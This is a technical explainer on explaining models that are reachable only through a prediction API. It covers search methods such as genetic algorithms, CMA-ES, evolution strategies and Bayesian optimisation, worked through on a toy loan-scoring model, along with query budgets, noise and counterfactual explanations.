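# Explaining a model through its prediction API with evolutionary and other derivative-free search

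## What a query-only explanation is and how search produces one

Outsiders can reach many machine-learning models only through a *prediction API*, an interface that accepts an input and returns the model's output. The API doesn't show the model's code, its weights (the numbers learned in training) or its gradients (derivatives that measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly). Outsiders therefore have to work with *queries*, each of which is one input sent to the model and the output received. The *query budget* is the number of queries that money, time or rate limits allow.

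A query-only explanation is an account of a model's behaviour based only on querying the model. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as a tool that helps people understand certain aspects of a model, and adds that it need not capture the model's full behaviour. Query-only explanations need that allowance because understanding an arbitrary interface purely by querying it is computationally intractable in general (*Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, 2026).

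There are usually too many candidate explanations to try them all, so finding a good one is a search problem. If gradients are available, the search can follow them towards a better candidate. Otherwise it needs *derivative-free optimisation*, which looks for better solutions using only the values of the function being optimised, without its exact derivatives. An *evolutionary algorithm* is a derivative-free method that keeps a set of candidates, varies them, scores them and retains the better ones.

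The literature uses "black box" in two senses. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a black-box optimiser, which works from input-output pairs, from a black-box model, which is too complex for people to follow. A large neural network is a black-box model even to its owner, who has *inside access* (also called white-box access), the ability to read or run a model's weights, activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes on the way to its answer.

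### What the API returns and what it withholds

*Adapting in the Dark* (2026) separates three levels of output from a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. The most detailed is the vector of logits, which has one raw, unbounded number per class. Next are the probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the logits so that they add up to 1. The least detailed is the single most likely class, sometimes with one confidence figure. Most commercial APIs return the probabilities because customers want to know which predictions are uncertain, and many hide the logits because logits make the model easier to copy.

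The most important factor for a search is whether the model returns a number. Under *score access* it returns one, such as a probability, while under *label-only access* it returns only its final decision. Labels alone still carry a good deal of information. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) recounts that Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 how repeated queries can approximate a model whose API returns only the predicted class.

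Language models return free text, which has no obvious score, but some APIs add one in the form of log probabilities. Google Cloud defines these as the logarithm of the probability that a token (a piece of text about four characters long) appears in the output. Its interface lets users set how many of the most likely tokens to report at each position. An investigator can then ask a yes-or-no question and see how probable "yes" was, which amounts to score access.

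Providers differ on whether their APIs return log probabilities. In 2026, OpenAI's API reference for *Create a model response* lists them as an optional output. It also offers the model's reasoning tokens, the text generated before the final answer, but only in encrypted form. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply confirmed that models in the 3.x series no longer return them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents a layer that lets OpenAI's software call Claude models, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

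An investigator who sees only text can still get a score by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, using one query per answer. The Anthropic layer suits this method because it leaves the model's output random. It ignores the seed, a number that would make random choices repeatable, and on recent models it rejects a lower temperature, which would make the choice of words less random. The same input can therefore produce different text each time, and a search has to cope with that noise. A cleverer method uses logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the chance of a chosen token. Carlini and colleagues (2024), whose work *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* also describes, adjusted this setting repeatedly and recovered hidden logits by binary search. The Anthropic layer ignores logit bias too, so this method does not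 work there.

### A loan API

One small model is enough to show how all this works. A lender runs an API that takes three inputs: income (0 to 100, in thousands), debt (0 to 60, in thousands) and years in the current job (0 to 20). It computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{\text{income} - 2\cdot\text{debt} + 2\cdot\text{years} - 20}{10}\right)}$$

and approves the loan if the score is above 0.5. That happens exactly when income − 2·debt + 2·years comes to more than 20. A thousand of extra debt therefore hurts an applicant twice as much as a thousand of extra income helps.

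An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 3 years in the job gets 30 − 24 + 6 − 20 = −8 inside the brackets and a score of 0.31, so the API returns a refusal. The reader can see the rule, which the investigator cannot, and can check the results of a search against it. Real credit models have many more inputs, which interact in ways this one lacks, so success on this example is not evidence that a search would succeed on a real model.

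### Propose, query, score, keep and vary

An evolutionary search repeats four steps.

1. Propose some candidates, at random or by altering a known input.
2. Query the model with each of them.
3. Score each candidate. Its *fitness* is the number or numbers by which the search ranks its candidates.
4. Keep the better ones and vary them to make the next batch.

In evolutionary computation, as *EVO-LRP* (2025) describes it, the candidates are called a population, small random changes are mutation, mixing two candidates is recombination, and keeping the better ones is selection.

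Suppose the investigator has score access and wants to know what would get the refused applicant approved. Nine queries might go like this:

| Round | Income | Debt | Years | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 12 | 3 | 0.31 | refuse |
| 1 | 36 | 12 | 3 | 0.45 | refuse |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 0.40 | refuse |
| 1 | 30 | 12 | 4 | 0.35 | refuse |
| 1 | 27 | 14 | 3 | 0.18 | refuse |
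| 2 | 36 | 10 | 3 | 0.55 | approve |
| 3 | 35 | 10 | 3 | 0.52 | approve |
| 3 | 33 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | refuse |
| 3 | 39 | 12 | 3 | 0.52 | approve |

Round 1 makes four random changes. The two best are the higher income and the lower debt, so round 2 combines them and gets an approval. Round 3 mutates the candidates kept so far to find approvals that require less change from the applicant. With label-only access, round 1 would have produced four identical refusals, so the search could not have ranked the income of 36 above the income of 27. It would have had to keep guessing until a change produced an approval.

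By round 3, a single fitness number is no longer enough. Moving to an income of 35 and a debt of 10 changes two inputs by a total of 7 thousand. Moving to an income of 39 changes only one input, but by 9 thousand. Neither is better on both measures, so both belong to the *Pareto front*, the candidates that cannot be improved on one aim without becoming worse on another. This front covers only the approvals found so far, and further queries could displace either candidate. The round 2 candidate is excluded because it also changes two inputs, but by a total of 8 thousand rather than 7. Evolutionary algorithms can easily keep track of such a front because they already maintain many candidates, and Zhou and colleagues count this among their main attractions for explanation.

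*Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) describes the same process in the abstract form that theorists use. At step *t*, the algorithm picks a point based on everything it has seen, receives the function's value there, and adds the pair to its history. The running time is the number of queries until it first hits the optimum, and computation between queries is not counted. This is close to the right measure for an API that charges by the call. However, the theory has no rule for when to stop, and an investigator with a real API usually cannot tell whether the best candidate so far is optimal, so the search often ends when the budget runs out.

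### Searching over inputs and searching over explanations

Every candidate in the table was an applicant, and evaluating each one took a query. A search can also run over explanations themselves, such as formulas, rules or short programs. In that case, the investigator sends one batch of queries, stores the answers, and can test any number of candidate formulas against them without querying the model again.

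The candidate rule "approve if income is above 34" matches the API on eight of the nine stored decisions, failing only on the applicant with an income of 36 and a debt of 12. A second candidate, "approve if income − 2·debt is above 14", matches all nine. Each rule is a *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to imitate the outputs of the model being explained. The share of matching decisions measures *fidelity*, which is how closely a surrogate or explanation agrees with the model on a stated set of inputs.

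Fidelity is measured on a stated set of inputs, and a rule that matches the model on those inputs can fail on others. The rule with perfect fidelity leaves out years in the job. It still matched the API on all nine queries because eight of them had 3 years and the other had 4. For an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 10 years in the job, the API returns a score of 0.65, an approval, but the rule predicts a refusal.

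Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), in *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, wrote this kind of search as a single minimisation:

$$\hat{p} = \underset{p}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, p, Z, \Pi_x) + \Omega(p)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and *Z* is a set of randomly altered copies of *x* on which the investigator has queried the model. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the program *p* disagrees with the model on *Z*, and the weights $\Pi_x$ make copies close to *x* count for more. The term Ω(*p*) penalises complexity. Without it, the search could return a program too large to read. The prototype allowed only programs with fewer than eight parts. It searched by simulated annealing, a derivative-free method that keeps altering one candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Other search methods, such as an evolutionary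 algorithm, could minimise the same expression.

*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) measures how much search can add without further queries in a related problem, in which a language model writes programs to solve tasks from examples. The search evolved programs the model had already written, checking them against stored examples and making no further calls. It solved about 9.9 more tasks than using those programs unchanged when the budget was one call, and about 9.2 more when it was two. The comparison rests on three draws of starting programs, and the aim was to solve tasks rather than to imitate a hidden model. In both problems, though, search saves queries because checking a candidate against stored examples takes only computer time.

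A method can also combine the two kinds of search. *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (Zhou and Hu, 2023) contrasts two methods for explaining a single prediction. LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate inputs near the original, on both sides of the model's decision boundary, and then fits an ordinary decision tree to the model's predictions for them. GPX samples nearby inputs without evolution, then evolves a formula to fit the model's predictions.

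A surrogate need not be readable, either. In *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to a small sample of a large model's answers to replace most further calls. This surrogate saved queries but did not explain the large model. It did not need to, because their purpose was to adapt the large model to new tasks.

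### Four questions and who asks them

A person affected by a model's output may want to know what change to the input would alter it. The answer is a *counterfactual*, a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different, specified output. Zhou and Hu's example is "the model would have approved a loan if your income were $5000 higher". They call a concrete set of changes that would alter the decision *recourse*. Our applicant could aim for an income of 35 and a debt of 10. Some counterfactuals are useless to the recipient, such as those that require becoming younger, and a method called GeCo lets its user rule them out.

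*Which parts of the input mattered?* This question is most useful to developers, because they know which parts should matter. Zhou and Hu describe an image model that identifies a cat by its surroundings. Even if the model were right on every test photograph, a list of the regions that influenced its answers would expose the problem. Such a list is less useful to an applicant, because learning that debt weighed heavily does not tell them how much of it to pay off.

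A search can also look for the input that most strongly produces a chosen output. For the loan API, the result is predictable, since an income of 100, no debt and 20 years in the job push the score almost to 1. With images or text, nobody can guess the result in advance, and it can show a developer that the model responds strongly to something it should ignore. However, the search may find inputs that nobody would ever submit. To discourage this, the fitness can include *plausibility*, which is how closely a constructed input resembles real inputs. Counterfactuals also need to be plausible, because showing that an impossible applicant would be approved helps no one.

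An auditor has to judge how a model treats everybody, and a single counterfactual gives little evidence of that. A readable rule that matches the model across a representative set of applicants is a better starting point, provided its fidelity is known and high. But auditors can also compute counterfactuals for many applicants. CERTIFAI, another genetic algorithm that Zhou and Hu describe, measures how far inputs lie from their nearest counterfactuals and compares that distance across the values of a chosen feature. If women have to change more than men to get the same approval, the auditor has found a disparity to investigate without extracting a rule.

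### Where the approach came from

Query-only explanation is older than the prediction API. In 1995 Andrews, Diederich and Tickle argued that neural networks would not reach their potential without some capacity for explanation, and they proposed rule extraction, which turns a trained network into something a person can read. Decompositional methods did this by examining units inside the network. Pedagogical methods needed only queries, because they treated the network as an oracle and learned rules from its answers. In 2003 Johansson, König and Niklasson proposed G-REX, a pedagogical method that uses genetic programming, a form of evolutionary computation that evolves formulas and programs. The same three researchers extended it to new tasks in *The Truth is in There* (2004), where they rewarded each candidate rule for fidelity to the network and penalised it for length. They tested the method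 on four car brands, predicting four weeks ahead whether an unusually large share of people would name the brand first when asked about car advertising. The extracted rules were right 85% of the time on average, against 82% for the networks and 62% for decision trees trained directly on the data. But a rule can be accurate without being faithful to the network. For Hyundai the rule scored 94% and the network 74% over the same 50 test weeks, so the two must have disagreed in at least ten of them. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) describes pedagogical extraction as fitting a transparent model to the original training instances, with the opaque model's predictions as targets, but someone who has only an API seldom has those instances.

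Singh and colleagues' programs of 2016 belong to a later wave of work that explained one prediction at a time instead of trying to describe a whole model. GPX and LORE applied evolutionary search to that task, and CERTIFAI and GeCo applied it to counterfactuals. Researchers began to see themselves as a field around 2022, when the first workshop on evolutionary computation and explainable AI took place. Its organisers reviewed the year in a short paper in Mora and Esparcia-Alcázar's *Evo\* 2023 Late-Breaking Abstracts* (2023). Zhou and Hu's survey, from the same year, still called the use of evolution for explanation uncommon, and Zhou and colleagues published a longer survey in 2024. Both surveys name models behind an API as a natural use for evolutionary search. They were written by evolutionary computation researchers who set out to show that the method is suitable, so the recommendation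 is worth checking against individual experiments, especially those that compare evolution with simpler kinds of search. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) addresses what happens to an explanation after it is produced. It proposes keeping the surrogate together with a base of recorded observations and the procedure that produced the surrogate, and maintaining all three for as long as the model is in use.

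## Choosing a search method and planning the queries

The search on behalf of the refused loan applicant stored each applicant as three numbers, ranked them by score, used mutation and recombination, and ended after nine queries. Those choices were taken for granted, but an investigator with a real API has to make them deliberately. The algorithm is the most obvious choice, but how the search stores candidates and what kind of output it can read often have more effect on the number of queries needed.

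### Encoding the candidates

An *encoding* is the form in which a search stores and alters a candidate. Before each query, code converts this form into a valid input for the API. For a loan applicant, the natural encoding is a list of numbers, and the main problem is that these numbers have different scales. A random change of 5 is small for an income that ranges from 0 to 100 but large for years in the job, which range from 0 to 20. Rescaling every input to range from 0 to 1 fixes this, because a mutation of 0.05 then changes each input by 5% of its range.

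Categories need more care. If the lender also asked about housing, and the encoding used 1 for renting, 2 for owning and 3 for living with parents, any algorithm that averages candidates would treat owning as halfway between the other two. Swapping whole categories is safer, and genetic algorithms do this easily. Searches for which parts of an input mattered usually encode each query as a string of bits, with 1 for each part it keeps and 0 for each part it hides. Formulas and programs are usually encoded as trees, in which each operation branches into its operands.

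Rules about valid inputs belong in the encoding too. If the search cannot change an applicant's age, it will not waste queries on counterfactuals that require the applicant to become younger.

The encoding also fixes the *dimension*, the number of values the search has to set. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, but dividing it into 50 regions, each kept or hidden, leaves only 50 binary values. The number of queries tends to grow with the dimension, so the search is likely to need far fewer queries, a reduction that is hard to match by changing the algorithm. However, the search can no longer find anything smaller than a region.

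### What the output allows

With score access, two queries are enough to measure how strongly one input affects the output. Raising only the refused applicant's income, from 30 to 31, gives a score of about 0.332, and lowering it to 29 gives about 0.289. The estimated slope is

$$\frac{0.332-0.289}{31-29}\approx 0.021 \text{ per thousand of income.}$$

The exact derivative is also 0.021. Two more queries put the slope for debt at about −0.043 per thousand, and another two put the slope for years at about +0.043 per year. From these six queries, we know which way to move each input and which inputs matter most at this point. We can also estimate the raise the applicant needs. Reaching a score of 0.5 takes another 0.19, or a raise of about 9 thousand at 0.021 per thousand. The true figure is just over 8 thousand, because the curve gets steeper as the score rises.

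With label-only access, the same method fails. The API returns a refusal for both incomes, so the difference is zero, as it is for every pair of incomes below 38. A search that ranks candidates by their labels therefore can't tell which refused candidates are closer to approval. An investigator can instead find any approved applicant, however distant, and then search for the boundary. An income of 100 is approved and an income of 30 is not, so repeatedly querying the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change locates the boundary to within about 0.55 thousand after seven queries. From then on, the search can rank approved candidates by their distance from the original applicant, which takes no queries to compute. Alternatively, the search can treat the label as a hidden smooth score cut off at a threshold and estimate that score, as *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) does for counterfactuals.

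Scores can also be flat. An applicant with no income, a debt of 60 and no years in the job scores about 0.0000008. If the API rounds to two decimals, adding thousands in income leaves the output at 0.00. If the API returns enough digits, searching on the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), helps because it undoes the squashing of scores near 0 and 1. In the loan API, the log-odds rise by 0.1 for every thousand of income, wherever the applicant starts.

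Language models have a similar problem, because an API that reports log probabilities does so for only a few tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, and each covered only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. If the token of interest is not on that list, the investigator knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one reported. The search then can't tell which changes to the input raise the token's probability until one of them brings the token onto the list.

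### Five update rules

A *genetic algorithm* builds each new candidate from two parents. To choose a parent, it typically draws a few candidates at random and takes the fittest. The child copies each value from one parent or the other, and each value then has a small chance of changing at random. Combining the applicants (36, 12, 3) and (30, 10, 3) can produce (36, 10, 3), which was the first approval in the loan search. The method doesn't need arithmetic on the values, so it works on bits, categories, text and trees.

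*Differential evolution* uses the differences between existing candidates as its mutations. For each candidate in turn, called the target, it picks three others and computes

$$v = a + w\,(b-c),$$

where *w* is a constant, usually between 0.4 and 0.9. It then mixes *v* with the target, value by value, and keeps the result if it scores at least as well as the target. Take the refused applicant as the target, with *a* = (36, 12, 3), *b* = (30, 10, 3), *c* = (30, 12, 4) and *w* = 0.5. The result is *v* = (36, 11, 2.5), which scores 0.475 against the target's 0.31. If the mixing step takes all three values from *v*, the new candidate replaces the target. Steps start large while the population is spread out and shrink as it gathers around a solution, so nobody has to set a schedule for them.

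*CMA-ES*, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, keeps a cloud instead of a fixed set of candidates. The cloud is a normal distribution with a centre *m*, an overall width σ and a covariance matrix *C*, which records its shape. In each round the method draws λ candidates $x_i = m + \sigma y_i$, where each $y_i$ comes from a normal distribution with covariance *C*. It ranks them and updates the centre and the shape from the best μ:

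$$m \leftarrow m + \sigma\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{i:\lambda}, \qquad C \leftarrow (1-c_1-c_\mu)\,C + c_1\, p\,p^{\top} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{i:\lambda}\, y_{i:\lambda}^{\top}.$$

Here $y_{i:\lambda}$ is the step that led to the *i*-th best candidate, the weights $w_i$ favour the best candidates and add up to 1, *p* is a running record of the centre's recent moves, and $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ are small learning rates. The width σ grows when successive moves point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out. In the loan example, the better candidates tend to combine higher income with lower debt. The update adds this pattern to *C*, so later draws change the two together. For *d* inputs, the matrix has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 6 for the loan API, 1,275 for 50 inputs, and more than 11 billion for the pixels of the photograph.

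*Natural evolution strategies* estimate an uphill direction and then take a step along it. A common form uses the estimator

$$g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x+\sigma e_i)\,e_i .$$

The current input is *x*, and *F* is the fitness. Each $e_i$ is a random direction, a list of *d* numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The width σ sets how far from *x* the queries go, and *n* is the number of queries. Directions that lead to a high fitness get a large weight, so *g* tends to point uphill. On average, *g* equals the gradient of a blurred version of *F*, in which the value at each point is the mean of *F* over a cloud of width σ around that point. The method then replaces *x* with *x* + α*g*, where α is the step size. "Natural" refers to a correction for the shape of the cloud. When the cloud is round and its width is fixed, this correction only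 rescales the step.

In this raw form the estimator wastes queries, because most of each weight is the fitness at *x* itself, which contains no information about direction and averages out slowly. For the refused applicant, with σ set to one thousand for income and debt and to one year for time in the job, it takes about 220 queries to bring the random error in the income slope down to the size of the slope. Querying mirrored pairs, *x* + σ*e* and *x* − σ*e*, and using half their difference as the weight cancels the fitness at *x*, so ten pairs, or 20 queries, achieve the same precision. That is still more than the six queries it took to measure all three slopes one by one. Random directions are useful when there are thousands of inputs, because measuring every slope separately takes 2*d* queries before the search can take its first step, while a few dozen random pairs give a rough direction.

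*Bayesian optimisation* spends computing time to save queries. It fits a statistical model to all the answers so far, usually a Gaussian process, which supplies a prediction and an uncertainty for every input not yet queried. The next query goes to the input with the largest expected improvement. If *J* is a cost to minimise and *J*\* is the lowest cost found so far,

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,J^*-J(x))\big]=(J^*-\mu)\,\Phi(z)+s\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{J^*-\mu}{s},$$

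where μ and *s* are the predicted mean and standard deviation at *x*, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. Suppose the best cost so far is 7. A candidate with a predicted cost of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has an expected improvement of 0.0004. Another with a predicted cost of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 has an expected improvement of 0.40. The method queries the latter, despite its worse prediction, because it has a real chance of being much better. After each answer it refits the model. The standard fitting procedure takes time proportional to the cube of the number of stored answers, which limits it to a few thousand queries.

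### Matching the method to the problem

The working ranges in the table are rules of thumb, and each has exceptions. For example, Guerrero and Rojas ran a form of Bayesian optimisation on inputs with 784 features.

| Method | Input type | Dimension | Noisy answers | Typical budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Bits, categories, text, trees, mixtures | Any, if recombination makes sense | Tolerable if survivors get fresh queries | Thousands |
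| Differential evolution | Numbers | Up to about 100 | Weak, since one lucky score can hold its place | Thousands |
| CMA-ES | Numbers | Up to a few hundred | Good with a larger population | Hundreds to tens of thousands |
| Natural evolution strategies | Numbers | Thousands or more | Good, since every step is an average | Thousands to millions |
| Bayesian optimisation | Numbers, some categories | Up to about 20 | Good, since the model includes noise | Tens to hundreds |
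| Random search | Anything | Any | Weak on single readings | Whatever the others get |

The table includes random search because every other method has to beat it with the same number of queries to show that a good result came from the algorithm and not from an easy problem. For a fair comparison, random search should also be allowed to stay near the original applicant. The loan search found an approval with a total change of 7 thousand on its seventh query. If random search draws incomes and debts uniformly from their full ranges, only 0.2% of its candidates are approvals that close to the original, so it needs 500 queries on average. If it draws only from changes that total 10 thousand or less, the share rises to 6% and the average falls to about 17 queries. Staying near the original applicant therefore accounts for most of evolution's apparent advantage, and a single seven-query run is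 weak evidence that evolution explains the rest.

The no-free-lunch theorem is another reason for caution. David Wolpert and William Macready showed in a 1997 paper that all search algorithms that never repeat a query perform equally well when averaged over every possible function. For example, suppose a model can only approve or refuse each of three applicants, which makes eight possible models. If the search queries one applicant and gets a refusal, four models remain. Whichever of the other two applicants it queries next, two of the four models approve and two refuse. The first answer doesn't help in choosing the second query, so no strategy for choosing could have an advantage.

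The theorem implies that an algorithm can beat random search only by suiting some regularity in the model, so success on one kind of model is weak evidence about another. The theorem doesn't imply that all methods are equally good on the models people build, because most of the functions it averages over give unrelated outputs for neighbouring inputs. A credit model that behaved like that would be useless to the lender. Real scores usually change gradually with at least some inputs, and methods based on mutation, slopes or Gaussian processes all exploit this. Experiments are needed to find out how much they gain on a particular API.

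### How the cost grows with dimension

The theory of derivative-free search is most complete for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global one. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) shows that searching along random directions on these functions usually takes at most *d* times as many steps as a standard gradient method. The journal version (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2015) gives this result for both smooth and non-smooth functions.

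Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, express the same penalty as a factor of √*d* in the error left after *k* steps. The error shrinks like √(1/*k*) with gradients and like √(*d*/*k*) with pairs of function values, so reaching the same error takes *d* times as many steps with function values. Their estimator takes the difference between two function values, divides it by the distance between the two points, and multiplies the result by the random direction. They also prove that no method using such noisy function values can do better by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

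*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) shows that the penalty remains even when the values contain no noise. It concerns the number of queries that algorithms making no random choices need, in the worst case, to get within a small multiple of 1/√*d* of the optimum. That number grows in proportion to *d* with gradients, but at least in proportion to *d*²/log(*d* + 1) with exact values alone, and a method from 1996 comes close to that limit. Up to logarithms, the penalty is again a factor of *d*. Kerger credits the solution to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and supplies a computer-checked proof of the lower bound. In the same setting, adding *n* yes-or-no inputs multiplies the number of queries by about 2ⁿ, which is about a million for 20 inputs.

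These are worst cases over large classes of functions, and a particular model may be far easier. It may also be harder, because few real models are convex and a search may settle on a candidate that is only better than its neighbours. Running the search from several starting points reduces that risk. The factor of *d* matters most for planning. Searching over 50 regions instead of 150,528 pixel values divides it by about 3,000. But the regions are yes-or-no choices, so the search then relies on the model not being a worst case.

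Duchi and colleagues' result also requires both values in a pair to share the same random disturbance, so that it cancels in the difference. Many APIs do not meet this condition. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) covers the case in which every query has its own noise. With noise of variance *s*², the error after *T* queries is at least proportional to √(*ds*²/*T*), even for strongly convex functions, the easiest bowl-shaped functions to minimize. With noisy gradients, the error would shrink in proportion to 1/*T*. Making a hundred times as many queries therefore reduces the error by a factor of at most 10 without gradients and by a factor of 100 with them.

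Jamieson and colleagues also found that an algorithm that learns only which of two candidates has the better score, with some errors, can improve at the same rate in *T* as one that sees noisy scores, although their own algorithm depends more heavily on the dimension. This supports methods that use only rankings, such as CMA-ES and most genetic algorithms. It doesn't help someone with label-only access, who cannot rank two candidates when both result in refusals.

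### When the same query gets different answers

Hosted language models vary their answers for two reasons. One is deliberate sampling, which the temperature setting controls on models that support it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not. The other is that the server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round each intermediate result, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified varying server load as the main reason nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic. A summary of the company's work posted on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different completions on standard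 software. After the company rewrote the key operations to ignore batch size, all 1,000 were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same fix into a widely available server program, but only the server's operator can switch it on.

The variation can be large. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) had language models make hiring, lending and triage decisions and sent identical inputs more than once. Three hosted models returned the same score on 34.8%, 45.1% and 55.6% of the repeated inputs, while a small model run locally at temperature zero did so on 97.3%. The researchers could not set the temperature for the hosted models, so deliberate sampling probably explains much of the gap. An investigator who also cannot set the temperature needs about the same number of repeats whatever the cause.

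The noise also depends on the probability itself. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times on open models and found that token probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. A search for the smallest change that flips a decision spends most of its queries around 0.5, in the middle of the noisy range. Staying away from 0.5 would not help, because the effect of a changed input shrinks along with the noise. Fu and colleagues found that the underlying logits fluctuate by similar amounts at all probabilities and that softmax compresses the fluctuation near 0 and 1. Softmax compresses the effect of a changed input in the same way.

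The basic remedy for noise is to repeat each query and average the answers. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of repeats, so halving it takes four times as many queries. Suppose a language model approves each loan applicant with the probability given by the loan formula and returns only the decision. To tell an income of 31 from one of 30 with reasonable confidence (a gap in approval rates of twice its standard error), the investigator needs about 3,700 answers for each income. To tell 36 from 30, about 94 for each are enough. When answers are noisy, large mutations therefore take far fewer queries to evaluate than small ones.

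The same applies to slopes. Using incomes of 35 and 25 instead of 31 and 29 makes the estimate five times less sensitive to noise in the scores. The curvature of the loan formula distorts the estimate by only about 1%, though a much wider gap would distort it more. It also helps to ask for a one-word answer where possible, because an early difference in a long answer can change everything after it. *M-GATE* (2026) gives this as the reason reasoning models vary most between runs.

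Choosing the best of many noisy readings introduces a subtler error, which averaging does not remove. If ten candidates all have a true score of 0.45 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the ten readings will on average be about 0.53, which looks like an approval. Morla and colleagues made a related mistake in an early draft. They compared the spread of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two identical runs, got a ratio of about 2.4, and read it as substantial disparity. Noise alone makes the spread of six readings larger than the difference between two, with an expected ratio of 2.25 if the noise is normally distributed.

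An evolutionary search selects candidates by their noisy scores in every generation, so candidates that scored well by luck accumulate. In differential evolution, a candidate with one overly favorable score can stay in the population until the end. The search should therefore query the surviving candidates again in each generation and rank them by all their scores. After the search, the investigator should test the winner with new queries and report only those results, because the earlier ones helped to select it.

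Models can also change during a search. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that no provider had confirmed, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, or about a 7% chance of a change during a month-long search. The same check costs very little, so a long search can include it by sending one fixed query at regular intervals. If the average answer shifts, the earlier results are best treated as answers from a different model. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) recommends running any two methods being compared on the same day and using an endpoint with a fixed version where the provider offers one.

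### The budget and when to stop

Suppose the model is noisy, so a genetic algorithm with 60 candidates and 100 generations queries each candidate three times. The search takes 18,000 calls, and testing the winner takes another 100. At an assumed price of $0.001 a call, the 18,100 calls cost $18.10, and at ten calls a second they take about 30 minutes. The price is plausible for short prompts, since Morla and colleagues paid less than ten dollars per model for a benchmark that needs at least 1,080 calls. One run is not enough for an experiment, however. Five runs with different random starts, each matched by a random search of the same size, take 181,000 calls and about five hours, and cost $181.

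*Caching* means storing the API's answers so that the search doesn't have to repeat a query. If the algorithm carries its 10 best candidates unchanged into each new generation, reusing their answers saves 2,970 calls. With a noisy model, however, a candidate that scored well by chance keeps that score. A compromise is to keep the old answers and add one fresh query per survivor in each generation. This still saves 1,980 calls, and the averages of long-lived candidates become steadily more accurate. If the API always returns the same answer to the same input, the repeats and the final test are unnecessary, and the whole search needs only about 5,000 calls.

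*Batching* saves time rather than money. If each call takes two seconds, 18,100 calls made one after another take ten hours, and reaching ten calls a second requires about 20 in progress at once. A genetic algorithm can easily run calls in parallel because the 180 queries in a generation do not depend on each other. Bayesian optimisation in its basic form needs each answer before it can choose the next query, so it cannot use parallel calls. Packing several inputs into a single prompt reduces the number of calls, but a language model's judgement of one applicant may then depend on the others in the list.

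A surrogate model can save the most calls. The search might query the API for every candidate in the first 20 generations, fit a simple model to the answers, and then send the API only the 15 candidates in each later generation that look most promising or most uncertain. That takes 7,300 calls including the final test, or $7.30 and 12 minutes. Xie and colleagues used a surrogate to replace most calls to a large language model, and called the real model only when the surrogate's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They needed only 1.38% of the calls of a query-heavy method. The saving will probably be smaller for an explanatory search, because their surrogate had to cover a fixed set of training examples, while a search keeps moving into regions where the surrogate has little data. The search will also readily select inputs that the surrogate overrates, so the winner has to be confirmed with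 the real API.

The budget limits how long a search can run, and any earlier stopping point is best decided before the first query. Stopping as soon as a reading looks good enough also selects for lucky readings. A sounder rule is to stop when the best average has improved by less than its own standard error over, say, 20 generations. If runs from different starting points then disagree, the remaining budget is better spent on new starts than on more generations. The queries for testing the winner should be set aside at the beginning, because continuing the search will always seem a better use of them while it is still improving.

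## Finding the smallest change that alters an output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain decisions without revealing how the model works. A counterfactual explanation states what the model would have returned if certain inputs had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Loan applicants can act on the explanation or contest it without understanding the model, and the lender gives away no trade secrets.

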